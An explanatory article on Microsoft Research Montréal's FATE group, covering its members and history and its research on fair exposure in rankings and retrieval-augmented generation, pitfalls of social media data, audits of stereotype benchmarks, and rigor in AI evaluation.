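# The FATE Researchers at Microsoft Research Montréal and Their Agenda

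## What is the Montréal FATE group, and who has worked in it?

FATE Montréal is a small research group in Microsoft Research's Montréal laboratory. FATE stands for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI. Its members study how search engines, recommender systems and, increasingly, programs that write text affect the people who use them and the people they describe. Fernando Diaz, a specialist in information retrieval (the branch of computer science behind search engines), set up the group in June 2018. Those who have worked there since include Alexandra Olteanu, Luke Stark, Asia Biega, Su Lin Blodgett and Q. Vera Liao. Most of them now have other employers, and several wrote important papers before they joined the group or after they left.

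### Founding and members

Before Microsoft had a FATE group in Montréal, Diaz had founded one at the company's New York laboratory with Kate Crawford, a scholar of the social consequences of AI, and Hanna Wallach, a machine-learning researcher. Diaz left in 2017 to direct research at the music service Spotify. When Microsoft Research announced Diaz's return, Diaz attributed the choice of Montréal to the strength of its AI researchers. Yoshua Bengio, then scientific director of Mila, Quebec's AI institute, welcomed the newcomers in the same announcement.

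Diaz, the group's founder, held the Montréal job from June 2018 to July 2020, according to his curriculum vitae (Diaz, 2026). It also lists a second role as assistant director of the laboratory, helping to manage twenty-five researchers. Diaz joined Google in September 2020, at first still in Montréal, and since 2023 has also held a tenured post at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh.

Stark arrived in the summer of 2018 as a postdoctoral researcher, after fellowships at Dartmouth and Harvard. He has two degrees in history and a doctorate in media, culture and communication, and is the only one of the six who came from outside computing. He is now an assistant professor at Western University in London, Ontario, where he studies how people who build AI systems understand concepts such as emotion and intelligence. After leaving Montréal, he also studied "physiognomic AI", software used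 to judge people's character or prospects from their bodies or behaviour.

Olteanu, a founding member according to Mila's *Alexandra Olteanu*, is a computational social scientist who has a doctorate from the Swiss university EPFL and came to Microsoft from IBM. She had already worked with Diaz on a word list for finding messages about disasters on social media, which they published with two colleagues in 2014.

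Biega came as a postdoctoral researcher with a doctorate in computer science from two Max Planck institutes in Germany. In Montréal she worked with Diaz, the legal scholar Michèle Finck and two others on how to apply data minimisation to recommender systems. Data minimisation is the rule in European law that an organisation should collect no more personal data than its purpose requires. She and four others also wrote the 2020 paper on expected exposure, the average attention that a search result receives over many rankings. By early 2021 Biega was running her own responsible computing group at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy.

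Blodgett studies language technology and how people's speech varies. She interned at Microsoft's New York laboratory in 2019, joined Montréal as a postdoctoral researcher in 2020, and finished her computer science doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 2021. On her web page, Blodgett records promotions to senior researcher in May 2022 and principal researcher in September 2025. By April 2026 the page described the Microsoft job in the past tense. Mila's *Su Lin Blodgett* now lists her as an independent visiting researcher.

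Liao, a human-computer interaction researcher, also came from IBM and was a principal researcher in Montréal by 2024. In mid-2025 she was still at Microsoft Research but already "incoming" at the University of Michigan, whose page *Q. Vera Liao* now lists her as an associate professor. She is interested in explanation, the communication of uncertainty, and what helps people decide correctly when to trust an AI system.

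In its 2018 announcement, Microsoft promised a multidisciplinary group that would draw on sociology, history, and science and technology studies. Judging by who held the jobs, the group came to consist of computer scientists who read unusually widely and one historian, and it often recruited co-authors from elsewhere.

### From fair algorithms to sociotechnical systems

Jennifer Chayes, who then ran three of Microsoft's laboratories, including Montréal, set out the group's first agenda. It would work on the fairness of data sets and algorithms, the transparency and interpretability of algorithms' output, accountability for that output, and ethical questions about AI and society. Apart from the ethical questions, these are mostly properties that an engineer might hope to improve in software, much like accuracy. The other disciplines were meant to help build "computational techniques that are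 both innovative and ethical".

Microsoft Research describes the group differently on the group's own page, which dates from some time later. It gives the aim as understanding the limits of computational systems and their effects on individuals and societies. It lists three projects: responsible text generation and ways of discovering its problems; objectionable behaviour, toxicity and addiction; and harms in information systems with several stakeholders, such as the searchers, publishers and advertisers who use a search engine. The page often uses the word "sociotechnical", which describes a view of a system as the software together with the people and institutions that build it, use it and live with the results.

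Search engines illustrate why people do this work. Their engineers want to rank pages by relevance, meaning how well each page serves the person who typed the query, but nobody can observe relevance. Social scientists call an abstract quality like this a *construct*, and the observable thing that stands in for it a *proxy*. Clicks are a convenient proxy because search engines log vast numbers of them. If more people click page A than page B, the engine moves A up.

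Whether clicks measure relevance is a question of *construct validity*, the degree to which a measurement captures the construct it is meant to measure. Suppose that two pages would serve searchers equally well, but thirty out of a hundred searchers click the upper one and ten click the lower. If the top position still gets thirty clicks after the pages are swapped, the engineers have been measuring position rather than relevance. Clicks can also miss relevance, since a searcher who reads the answer in the preview text under a link has found a relevant page without clicking. A bigger sample would fix neither problem. Diaz, by then at Google, addressed the wider risks of reading logged interactions as preferences in a 2021 workshop paper, which Google Research's *Fernando Diaz* summarises.

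This measurement problem becomes a sociotechnical one when people respond to the ranking. The engine moves clicked pages up, their higher position gets them more clicks, publishers write headlines to attract clicks, and searchers get used to trusting whatever comes first. An engineer who inspects only the code will find that it works exactly as its designers intended.

Olteanu's Microsoft Research page lists two current interests. The first is rigor in AI, with a focus on conceptual clarity, measurement and evaluation, and the second is human agency, with a focus on anthropomorphic systems, whose output people perceive as human-like. Her work on rigor studies AI researchers themselves. In a 2025 position paper, Olteanu, Blodgett, Diaz and seven others argued that rigor should cover more than the correct use of methods, and should include, for instance, how clearly researchers define their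 constructs. Diaz had left Montréal five years earlier, which suggests that the group's collaborations depend little on who currently works there.

Some of this drift comes from comparing different kinds of sources. Chayes was launching a group before a general audience, while a personal profile describes one person's interests. But the publications shifted in the same direction. Around 2020 the members were writing about rankings, search suggestions and data minimisation. In 2024 and 2025 Blodgett was announcing papers on how people design benchmarks (fixed tests for comparing AI systems), on the gap between research and practice in measuring harmful depictions of social groups, and on the phrases that make a chatbot seem human.

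### Research inside a company

The argument for doing this work at Microsoft is mostly about access. The group's page lists the teams behind Bing, Office, Xbox and Microsoft Turing, a language-model project, as close collaborators. Diaz describes working with the company's engineers as part of the job, and Biega advised product teams on fairness and privacy. Two of Diaz's papers suggest how such contact is useful. One, written with Olteanu and Gabriella Kazai in 2020, examines when the suggested completions in a search box become problematic. The other, from 2021, does the same for the ready-made replies that email programs suggest. An outsider can type queries into a search box and record the suggestions, but would find it much harder to learn how often real users see a bad one, or to meet with the person who could remove it.

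Critics doubt that companies do enough of this research, or use it. In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, Nur Ahmed and colleagues (2024) analysed more than six million articles and 32 million patent citations and found that most AI firms did little or no research on the ethical, social and legal sides of AI. The leading firms published much less of it than of conventional AI research, and less than leading universities did. Their papers on it covered a narrower range of topics, and company patents rarely built on the responsible-AI literature.

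The Montréal group looks like an exception to the criticism about breadth. Its members worked on data-protection law, the history of computing and emotion, and the burden that language technology places on speakers of African American Language. But the criticism about depth fits the group well, because it only ever had about half a dozen people.

The patent finding is harder to interpret because a patent citation is a doubtful proxy for influence on products. If a FATE researcher persuades a Bing engineer to drop a filter that blocks the wrong queries, no patent will record it. But outsiders can't check influence that leaves no public trace. On the group's page, Microsoft names four product partners but doesn't mention any product decision that the group changed.

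Newer work is evidence against a different complaint, that company researchers cannot publish criticism. The rigor paper appeared at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. In another 2025 position paper, Wallach and a large team that included Olteanu and Blodgett quoted a description of current AI evaluation as "a tangle of sloppy tests" and argued for methods from the social sciences. Both papers are blunt, but they criticize a whole field, which an employer can tolerate more easily than criticism of its own product. The studies of search and email suggestions are better evidence of independence, since Microsoft offers both.

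Like every corporate research group, the Montréal FATE group exists only as long as its employer supports it. In 2021 Stark turned down a Google Research Scholar Award to protest what Western University's *Charles Luke Stark* calls the company's unfair treatment of its AI ethics team. In early September 2026 Microsoft moved AI Frontiers, a unit of about fifty people in Microsoft Research, into its separate Microsoft AI division. Langford (2026), in *The End of AI Frontiers*, described the core philosophy of that division's leaders as "scaling, and aggressively not research". Langford had helped create the unit and was plainly unhappy to lose it, and the complaint was about AI research in general, not FATE specifically. Still, if Microsoft can do this to a unit that built AI agents, a much smaller group that studies harms has no obvious protection.

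### The group in late 2026

In December 2025 Microsoft Research's page for the Montréal group listed two people, Blodgett and Olteanu. The group was recruiting at the time, and a Bluesky post collected under *#FAcct2025* invited applications for internships with the Montréal team and its collaborators, on the perception, evaluation, uses and impacts of AI. Blodgett had left by April. By autumn 2026 the group's old web address showed Microsoft Research's *FATE*, a general description of the company's work in the area that mentioned another Microsoft group, the Sociotechnical Alignment Center, but not Montréal. In October the company offered buyouts to roughly a quarter of its workforce, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft offers voluntary exit packages to 60,000 staff* (2026).

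These facts do not show that the group has closed. Companies merge web pages for many reasons, and the buyout offer went to staff across the company. Some evidence also suggests that the group is still open. On 22 November 2026, Microsoft Research still named FATE as one of the Montréal laboratory's three research areas, alongside machine learning and reinforcement learning. Five days later, Mila still listed Olteanu as a principal researcher on the Montréal team.

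The organisers' list for the 2026 Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) is a useful check on institutional profiles, which are often out of date. It lists Olteanu under Microsoft Research Montréal and Agathe Balayn, a co-author of the rigor paper, under "Microsoft Research FATE", with no city. Blodgett, listed under Mila, was a general chair, and Stark, listed under Western, was a programme chair. Of the six, only Olteanu has a current Microsoft post.

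## How should a search or recommendation system divide attention among equally good results?

A search engine must order its results, even when several would serve the searcher equally well. Higher positions get more attention, so if the engine returns the same order every time for a query, the same result always benefits. A shop that is always listed second, below a competitor selling the same shoes at the same price, loses customers because of its position.

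In *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020), Diaz, Bhaskar Mitra and colleagues proposed ways to measure and reduce this problem. Diaz, Mitra and Biega were all at Microsoft in Montréal at the time. They were concerned about searchers as well as shopkeepers. Two groups of searchers may prefer different results that are about equally relevant, and an engine that always favours one group's choice serves the other group worse. A lawyer who needs every relevant document may stop reading before reaching some of them. A fixed order can also turn a tiny difference in relevance into a large difference in attention, so that a page that scores 0.81 may get twice the attention of one that scores 0.80.

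### Equal expected exposure

Their principle is that items equally relevant to an information need should get equal exposure on average. No single ranking can satisfy it, because one of two equally relevant items has to come first. But a system can use *stochastic ranking*, drawing a new order at random each time someone repeats the query. An item's *expected exposure* is its average exposure over those draws, so two items can have the same expected exposure even though one ranks above the other in each draw.

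Calculating exposure requires a model of how people browse. Diaz and colleagues borrowed theirs from existing measures of search quality. In the simplest, the chance that a searcher reaches a position is multiplied by a constant, called *patience*, with each step down the list. If patience is 0.5, the first three positions have exposures of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. A second model also includes the chance that a searcher finds something relevant and stops, so a result below a relevant one gets less attention than a result below an irrelevant one.

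Each item's target exposure is what it would receive from an imaginary system with perfect information about relevance. This system ranks the relevant items above the others and shuffles the order within each set. Each relevant item then appears equally often in each of the top positions, so its target exposure is the average exposure of those positions. When relevance is graded, the same reasoning applies within each grade.

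The loss measures how far a real system is from this ideal. For each item, subtract the target from the expected exposure and square the result, then add up the squares. Expanding the square splits the loss into three parts:

loss = disparity − relevance + constant

Disparity is the sum of the squared exposures, which grows as attention concentrates on a few items. The relevance term is twice the sum of each item's exposure multiplied by its target exposure, which grows as relevant items get more attention. The constant is the sum of the squared target exposures. It depends on the query but not on the system.

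With two equally relevant items, A and B, and a patience of 0.5, each item has a target of 0.75, the average of 1 and 0.5, so the constant is 1.125.

| | Exposure of A | Exposure of B | Disparity | Relevance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A always first | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 0.125 |
| Order chosen by coin flip | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 2.25 | 0 |

The coin flip removes the whole loss by lowering disparity, and the relevance term stays the same because both items deserve the attention equally.

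Randomness helps less when the shuffle includes items that are not equally relevant. With a third, irrelevant item whose target is 0.25, the loss is still 0.125 if that item always comes last and A always comes first. If the system shuffles all three, each gets an exposure of about 0.58. Disparity falls from 1.31 to 1.02, but the relevance term falls by more, from 2.375 to 2.04. The loss therefore rises to 0.167, so a complete shuffle scores worse on this measure than the unfair fixed order.

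Before she came to Montréal, Biega and two colleagues in Germany had also tied attention to relevance in a 2018 paper on "equity of attention", but they balanced attention across different queries. Diaz and colleagues objected that a system could then make up for an item's lost exposure by showing it to people who were looking for something else, so they balanced exposure separately for each information need.

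### Randomising real rankings

In 2020 few stochastic rankers were available for study, so Diaz and colleagues made some by randomizing existing rankings. They used 440 sets of results that research teams had submitted to a 2004 contest at TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, and recommendations from two models trained on MovieLens, a collection of 25 million film ratings. One method, Plackett–Luce sampling, fills the ranking from the top by drawing at random from the remaining items, with better odds for those the original system scored higher. The other swaps random pairs of items, regardless of score.

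With either method, the researchers could vary the randomness from none to a complete shuffle. More randomness lowered both disparity and relevance, which gave a curve for each system. The area under that curve summarises how much relevance the system keeps as disparity falls. The score-based method kept more relevance at every level of disparity, on both kinds of data.

This mainly tested the measure, because the researchers had chosen one method that they expected to be better. A conventional quality score did not show which method they had applied to a run, but they had calculated it from the original ranking, before any scrambling.

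They then tested whether training a system directly on expected exposure helps, using small neural networks and a collection of ten thousand web queries. Networks trained in two standard ways, to predict each page's relevance or to predict which of two pages was better, both reached an area of 0.229. A network trained on expected exposure reached 0.238, a statistically significant but small gain of 3.9 per cent. The gain was larger when the goal was equal exposure for groups of pages, where training on expected exposure reached 0.178, against 0.112 and 0.108 for the standard methods. However, the researchers used three bands of PageRank, a score that reflects the links pointing to a page, as a stand-in for demographic groups, so the result is only weak evidence about people.

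*Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) still uses the idea. It treats ordinary relevance training as a special case of a wider family of objectives, all defined by how a system distributes exposure.

But each searcher sees a single random ordering, not the average of a hundred. In *A Theoretical Framework for Risk Analysis of Stochastic Rankers*, Ganguly (2026) worked out how much a random reordering can change the quality of a single search. The answer depends on where the relevant results start and how far the system lets them move. Suppose only one result is relevant and the list's score is 1 divided by that result's position. If the result slips from first to second, the score falls from 1 to 0.5, whereas a slip from tenth to eleventh lowers it by less than 0.01. Ganguly's predictions closely matched the changes in systems submitted to a 2022 TREC contest. Swapping two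 equally relevant results is harmless, but systems can only estimate relevance, so some swaps will promote a bad result.

Diaz and colleagues acknowledged that researchers did not yet know how randomisation affects users' satisfaction, but suggested that randomising might help a platform keep its users and producers. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) casts doubt on this for platforms that match people with each other. Popular and less popular users may need different amounts of exposure to stay, so fair exposure is at best a rough proxy for what keeps them. If that is right, equal exposure has to be justified by its fairness rather than by its benefit to the business.

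### Fair to which authors?

People often worry more about how attention is divided among groups of producers, such as researchers in poorer countries, than among individual items. In 2019 Biega and Diaz, with Michael Ekstrand of Boise State University and Sebastian Kohlmeier of the Allen Institute for AI, ran a public contest on this problem, the TREC Fair Ranking Track. Participants received queries from the academic search engine Semantic Scholar, each with a short, unordered list of papers (Biega, Diaz and colleagues, 2020, *Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track*). They had to order the papers so that searchers found relevant work and each group of authors got exposure in proportion to its relevance. Queries recurred many times, and a system could return a different order each time.

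The organisers did not tell participants which author groups they would use, because they wanted systems that would be fair under any grouping. They then scored the results under two groupings. One split authors by whether they worked in an advanced or a developing economy, and the other split them into four groups by h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has written.

One entry shuffled the papers. It did well on fairness but worst on usefulness to searchers. More awkwardly, the order of the systems from fairest to least fair changed with the definition of the groups. So the contest could identify systems that were fair to a particular set of groups, but not systems that were fair in general.

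More data would not necessarily solve this, because the choice of groups and goals is partly moral. *Fairness in Ranking*, a survey by Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022), makes that point and describes a different goal, proportional representation. In its example, a university scores four men and four women and interviews the top four, who are three men and one woman. To get two of each, it can replace the fourth-placed man with the next woman on the list, which lowers the interviewees' total score from 47 to 45. Equal expected exposure would not require the change, since no two applicants have the same score. Someone who trusts the scores may prefer equal expected exposure, while someone who thinks they reflect past discrimination probably won't.

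Biega and colleagues also had doubts about their data. They counted a paper as relevant if at least one searcher had clicked on it, but a click might only mean that the title looked interesting. Searchers may also favour famous authors, a bias the track was meant to counteract. The organisers had author annotations for only 2,866 of 5,620 papers, partly because a bug had excluded some papers with medium-length author lists. They did not know whether the gaps affected some groups more than others. Because the papers to be ranked came from the top few results that Semantic Scholar had displayed, reordering them could not help an author whom the engine had already left out.

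The organisers changed several of these things the next year. They adjusted the clicks for position, added a task in which systems searched the whole collection, and adopted expected exposure as the official measure (Biega, Diaz and colleagues, 2021, *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track*). Participants ranked papers a hundred times for each of 200 queries. The best entries all varied their rankings between repetitions, which the measure rewards. They also all used outside data, so it's hard to say how much the variation contributed.

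Researchers still use the track's data, though not always its original measure. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (2026) uses the data to test ranking models that reason before they answer. The fairness score it uses compares each group's exposure in one fixed list with a target based partly on world population, so a system can score well without randomizing its rankings.

### Groups of users

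On a job site, it matters who sees an advertisement as well as how often people see it. *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (Wu, Mitra and colleagues, 2022) extended expected exposure to account for both. Diaz, by then at Google, co-wrote the paper.

Their example has four job seekers and four jobs. Suppose two of the people are men and two are women, and two of the jobs pay well and two pay badly. Everyone is qualified for every job, and the site shows one job at a time, so ideally it should show each person each job 25 per cent of the time. If it instead shows each person only two of the jobs, half the time each, every exposure is off by 25 percentage points. An individual-level measure therefore gives the same score whichever two jobs each person sees. A site that shows everyone one good job and one bad job scores the same as a site that shows men the good jobs and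 women the bad ones.

The group measures can detect when a group of users sees a group of items too often or too rarely, because they average the errors within each group before squaring them. If a man sees one of two well-paid jobs too often and the other too rarely, his errors cancel out, but if men see both jobs too often, the errors remain. Wu and colleagues define six measures, which combine individual users, groups of users or all users with individual items or groups of items. A system with no error for individual users and individual items has none on the other five measures, but the reverse does not hold.

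To find out how often the measures give different results, the researchers tested fifteen film recommenders, each at seven levels of randomness, on ratings from about six thousand MovieLens users. They grouped users by gender or age and films by genre. Rankings of the systems by the individual measure generally differed greatly from rankings by the other five, so improving a system on that measure alone may not make it fairer to groups. A job site would be a more important test, because unequal exposure in film recommendations harms few people.

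### When a language model reads the results

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model writes its answer from documents that a search component fetches. The model often receives only the first few, so a useful document just below the cut-off gets no exposure.

Kim and Diaz (2025), in *Towards Fair RAG*, tested whether random ranking could share places in the results more fairly without making the answers worse. They combined three search methods with four language models to make twelve systems, and ran them on seven tasks that draw on a user's past documents. For each request, they drew a hundred rankings and passed the top five documents from each to the model. They counted a document as useful if the model did better with it than without it, whether or not a person would have called it relevant.

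The trade-off was not severe. For the two tasks that Kim and Diaz report in detail, a straight-line fit to the results implies that going from a fixed ranking to a complete shuffle lowers ranking quality by 0.09 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Answer quality fell mainly when rankings were close to random. There it dropped significantly in 21 of 24 comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.20, from starting scores of 0.22 to 0.67.

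With less randomness, most differences were not significant, and ten of the eleven significant ones were improvements. Kim and Diaz suggest that a fixed ranking may keep giving the model the same distracting document, or keep leaving out a useful one. Moderate randomness therefore seems to do little harm, though it may do some. One of the smallest systems lost 0.29 at a moderate level, yet the drop was not significant, so some of these comparisons must be very noisy.

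A model may not use every document it receives. Kim and Diaz used a separate model to check which documents supported each answer. As retrieval became fairer, the models used fewer of the documents they received, although exposure generally became more even among the documents that supported the answers. Kim and Diaz also warn that, if a company pays publishers whose work contributes to answers, random ranking could lead it to pay for irrelevant documents.

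Kim and Diaz assumed that a language model pays equal attention to all five documents, and chose models with short inputs partly to make this more plausible. The assumption may not hold for other models. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2026) varied the political or gender slant of the documents at each position and measured the slant of the answers. Some positions had more influence than others, and the pattern differed between models. At a few positions, a document's slant pushed the answer the opposite way. Zhao and colleagues also think that the main concern in RAG should be whether the answer is fair, not whether each document gets its share of exposure, though journalists whose articles never reach the model might disagree.

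Random ranking also does little about bias in the scores themselves. Tikoo (2026), in *Towards FairRAG*, applied Kim and Diaz's method to questions about notable people, using a collection of biographies split equally between women and men. Women got 9.41 per cent of the exposure with random ranking and 12.50 per cent with standard ranking, a difference that was not significant. Tikoo wanted equal exposure for women and men, while Kim and Diaz wanted it for equally useful documents, so this is not quite a failure of the method on its own terms. But the method gives better odds to documents with higher scores, so if the scores favour men, the random rankings will too. Tikoo also tried a ranker that corrected the gender balance. It raised women's share to 52.29 per cent, but the model correctly cited only 61 per cent of the people in its answers, down from 86.5 per cent with standard ranking.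 Tikoo ran only 80 trials per method and used one small language model, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

In *Who Benefits from RAG?*, Dehghan and McDonald (2026) studied whether a system answers questions about some subjects better than others, which is a different kind of fairness. They had two language models write articles and titles about cities, geography and military history, with and without retrieval. Retrieval raised average accuracy, but in most settings it widened the gap between groups of queries. In one test on geography articles, the gap between more and less popular subjects grew from 8.3 to 20.8 points on a 100-point measure of overlap with the real text. The exceptions were mostly in title writing, where one gap shrank from 10.8 points to 1.6. Giving documents equal exposure would not necessarily close such gaps. If there are only two useful documents about a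 small town, a system can treat both fairly and still write a poor article about the town.

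## Do data sets and benchmarks measure what researchers say they measure?

A fair ranking depends on good judgements of relevance, and the organisers of the TREC contest had to base theirs on clicks. Researchers who use posts to study people, or test questions to study language models, also have data about one thing when they want to know about another. The Montréal researchers have examined both kinds of data and often found that the data did not measure what people said it did.

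### A storm seen through hashtags

*Social Data* (Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues, 2019) reviews what can go wrong when researchers draw conclusions from social data, the posts, links, clicks and searches that people leave on online platforms. Diaz was a co-author. Microsoft listed an earlier version (2017) more than a year before the Montréal group began.

Whether such data are good enough depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how a hashtag spreads during a storm can study posts with that hashtag. But if a city counts the hashtagged posts from each neighbourhood to find out which ones need help, it is using posts as a proxy for need. That proxy can fail at every stage of the work.

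People who use a platform are not a random sample of residents. A 2011 study found that Twitter over-represented men and city dwellers. People on a street without power may be unable to post, so a lack of posts can mean that everyone is fine or that nobody can get online. Many accounts don't belong to individuals. In one study that Olteanu and colleagues cite, organisations produced over 60 per cent of the content. Some automated accounts attach popular hashtags to spam, but others post emergency alerts, so deleting them all would also remove useful information.

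Collecting posts by hashtag narrows the data further. Tufekci, in *Big Questions for Social Media Big Data*, listed this as a persistent source of sampling bias. A person who writes "water coming up the stairs" may not stop to add the official tag. In 2014, Olteanu and Diaz helped to publish a list of disaster words in an attempt to catch more of these messages. Searching by location missed most Twitter messages, because fewer than 3 per cent carried coordinates, and samples of those that did leaned towards large cities.

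When the city processes the posts it has collected, mapping software may place those that name only the city at its centre, which makes downtown seem to need more help than it does. The city may also use a classifier to separate requests for help from expressions of sympathy. Language software often works less well on African American English, so the classifier could miss more requests from neighbourhoods where more people use it.

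Even simple counting can mislead. A study of pager messages sent on 11 September 2001 reported that anger rose through the day, but another researcher traced the rise to an automated message repeated on a single pager. In the storm, if the city counts posts instead of people, one resident who posts fifty times about a fallen tree will outweigh forty households that each post once about flooding.

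Finally, someone has to evaluate the map. Even if nine out of ten posts that the classifier flags really are requests for help, that score leaves out everyone who never posted. *Social Data* recommends measures that matter in the relevant field, such as lives or time saved, and warns that distant analysts may misread local events. The city could compare its map with emergency calls or send people to knock on doors.

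The review draws on many separate studies, a large share of them about Twitter in the early 2010s. The city can't learn from it which fault matters most or how to correct for it. But there is some evidence that such faults do damage. In 2015, two researchers tried to replicate ten known findings from social media research and failed with six. Collecting more posts would not have helped the city much, since most would come from the same sorts of people.

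### Tests for stereotypes

Tests of language systems have a similar weakness, often because "bias" is poorly defined. In 2020 Blodgett, Solon Barocas, Hal Daumé III and Hanna Wallach surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology. They found that the papers were often vague or inconsistent about what was harmful, to whom and why, and that the proposed measurements often did not fit the papers' stated reasons for them.

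In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, including Olteanu and Wallach, examined four benchmarks from 2018 to 2020 to see what happens when researchers turn such a vague idea into a benchmark. All four were built from pairs of contrasting sentences.

The benchmarks StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs test which of two sentences a language model rates as more probable. StereoSet mostly varies what a sentence says about a group, while CrowS-Pairs varies the group. On both, an ideal model rates the stereotypical sentence as more probable half the time. WinoBias and Winogender test whether software is better at working out whom a pronoun refers to when the pronoun matches the gender that dominates an occupation.

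The paper's title refers to a StereoSet item that opens with "I really like Norweigan [sic] salmon" and offers two possible next sentences. In one, an exchange student stars in art shows and plays, and in the other, the student stars on the football team. StereoSet categorizes the item as being about race and labels the first continuation a stereotype and the second an anti-stereotype. But Norwegian is a nationality, and the opening sentence is about a fish, which has nothing to do with either continuation. It is hard to see what a model's preference between the two could reveal about racism.

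Four of the researchers independently read items from all four benchmarks, noted what seemed wrong and merged their notes into a list of pitfalls. To find out how common such problems were, they then checked all 120 Winogender items and 100 random items from each of the other three benchmarks against the list.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Free of pitfalls | Free of pitfalls or with basic errors only |
|---|---|---|---|
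| StereoSet, choosing a word | 2,106 | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, choosing the next sentence | 2,123 | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 1,508 | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, solvable by grammar | 792 | 38% | 48% |
| WinoBias, needing world knowledge | 792 | 22% | 28% |
| Winogender | 120 | 58% | 59% |

The last column shows that careful editing would not have fixed these benchmarks. Basic errors include misspellings, missing words and pairs whose sentences are about different topics. Correcting every CrowS-Pairs item that had only these errors would raise the share of sound items from 3 to 7 per cent.

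Many of the deeper problems lie in the construct being measured, in this case stereotyping. One CrowS-Pairs item contrasts a Scottish horse with an American one, a comparison that involves no oppressed group. A StereoSet item treats the true statement that most people in Afghanistan are Muslim as a stereotype. Another contrasts a caring mother with a mean one. It can't detect the harmful belief that mothers are more caring than fathers, because it never mentions fathers.

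Other items have a clear enough target but measure it badly. One compares "Vince was poor" with "Vince was rich", but the sentence goes on to say that he had very little money, so only "poor" fits. In a sentence about a construction worker, a model may assign a higher probability to "wheelbarrow" than to "wheelchair" because "wheelbarrow" often appears near "construction", regardless of what the model has learned about disability.

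The scoring has problems too. A model that preferred every stereotype about one group and none about another could still average 50 per cent, the ideal score. The score also does not measure whether the model would ever produce either sentence, and some stereotypes are so demeaning that a model should rate them improbable for any group.

These percentages rest on a few people's judgement of small samples. Blodgett and colleagues also did not test whether removing the bad items would change any model's score. If the flaws were only random noise, a large gap between two models might still reflect a real difference. But some flaws are systematic. For example, CrowS-Pairs often contrasts a group with white people even when the group isn't a racial one, and a partial search found "poor" replaced by "white" 18 times. A disagreement over how to define stereotyping can't explain the result, because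 the researchers only asked whether each benchmark had a clear definition of its own.

Researchers kept using these tests after the audit. In 2023 Meta reported CrowS-Pairs and Winogender results for LLaMA, its new family of language models. A 2022 French version of CrowS-Pairs corrected some of the faults. Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman, who had worked on the original CrowS-Pairs, helped create a replacement called BBQ, which asks a model questions about people and checks whether it relies on stereotypes when it lacks the information to answer. The four audited benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest, since they predate chatbots and few people use a current model to choose between two sentences.

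Some critics would keep fairness tests but stop using them to rank models. *Benchmark suites instead of leaderboards for evaluating AI fairness* accepts that no model can be the fairest for every application, but defends benchmarks as a way to understand models. That seems right, provided that the benchmark items measure something.

### Making designers justify their choices

In *ECBD* (2024), Liu, Blodgett, Liao, Olteanu and colleagues proposed a way to catch these faults while a benchmark is still being designed. The name stands for evidence-centered benchmark design, and the idea comes from school testing. A school that wants to know who needs remedial reading lessons has to decide what reading ability is before it can write questions that test it.

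Benchmark designers should likewise begin with who will use the results, and for what. They then make five sets of choices:

- **Capability:** what the benchmark measures, and how the designers define it.
- **Content:** which test items could provide evidence of that capability.
- **Adaptation:** how to prompt or train each model for the test without putting some models at a disadvantage.
- **Assembly:** which of the available items to use, and whether they are enough.
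- **Evidence:** how to score each response and combine the scores.

For each, designers must describe what they chose, justify it, and support the justification with theory or experiments, such as checking an automatic score against human ratings. Under these rules, StereoSet's makers would have had to explain how a sentence about a drama-loving exchange student provides evidence of racial stereotyping, and they would probably have dropped the item.

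Liu and colleagues tried the method on three existing benchmarks: BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions from real users; SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks; and HELM, a much broader evaluation. The benchmarks' designers usually described their choices, but they justified fewer of them and rarely gathered evidence that the choices worked. They often defended a metric by calling it standard or pointing to earlier work.

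HELM, for example, measures social bias partly by counting words associated with different groups in a model's output, such as the surnames "gomez" and "martinez" for Hispanic people, and comparing the counts with an equal split. HELM's designers did not explain why an equal split was the right standard. A model that wrote accurately about Mexican history would not produce one. The designers also reused BoolQ's questions to measure bias, among other things, without explaining how questions collected for another purpose would reveal bias.

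Liu and colleagues consulted only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, not their websites or code, so they may have missed some justifications. More importantly, they did not build a new benchmark with the method and show that it measured something better. The method also takes time and money, and a hurried team could fill in its twenty-question worksheet without changing anything.

### Does the new model hallucinate less?

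People can make bad claims about results from even a good benchmark. *Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) extends rigor to the choices researchers make before and after they apply their methods, and divides it into six facets: epistemic, normative, conceptual, methodological, reporting and interpretative.

Suppose a company announces that its new model "hallucinates" 30 per cent less than the old one. The old model answered all 1,000 questions on a test and got 200 wrong. The new one declined to answer 300 of them and got 140 of the other 700 wrong.

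*Conceptual rigor* concerns what the company means by "hallucination". AI researchers have used the word for nonsense, factual errors, content missing from the input and content missing from the training data. If a model summarises a letter and adds a correct date that the letter left out, it has hallucinated by the third definition but not by the second. In ordinary English the word also implies perception, which may mislead readers about what went wrong.

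*Epistemic rigor* concerns the background knowledge the work relies on. If the company used another language model to spot the errors, it needs good reason to believe that such models can do so. The failure Olteanu and colleagues discuss at most length is research that assumes faces reveal character. *Normative rigor* concerns values. By counting only wrong answers, the company treats a refusal as harmless, which may suit a medical chatbot better than a search engine.

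*Methodological rigor* is the familiar part, and covers whether the questions resemble those that users ask and whether the graders applied the definition correctly. *Reporting rigor* covers which results the company publishes and how it presents them. The new model did make 30 per cent fewer errors, but it also gave 30 per cent fewer answers, and both models got 20 per cent of their answers wrong. A breakdown by subject might also show that the new model improved on sport and got worse on law.

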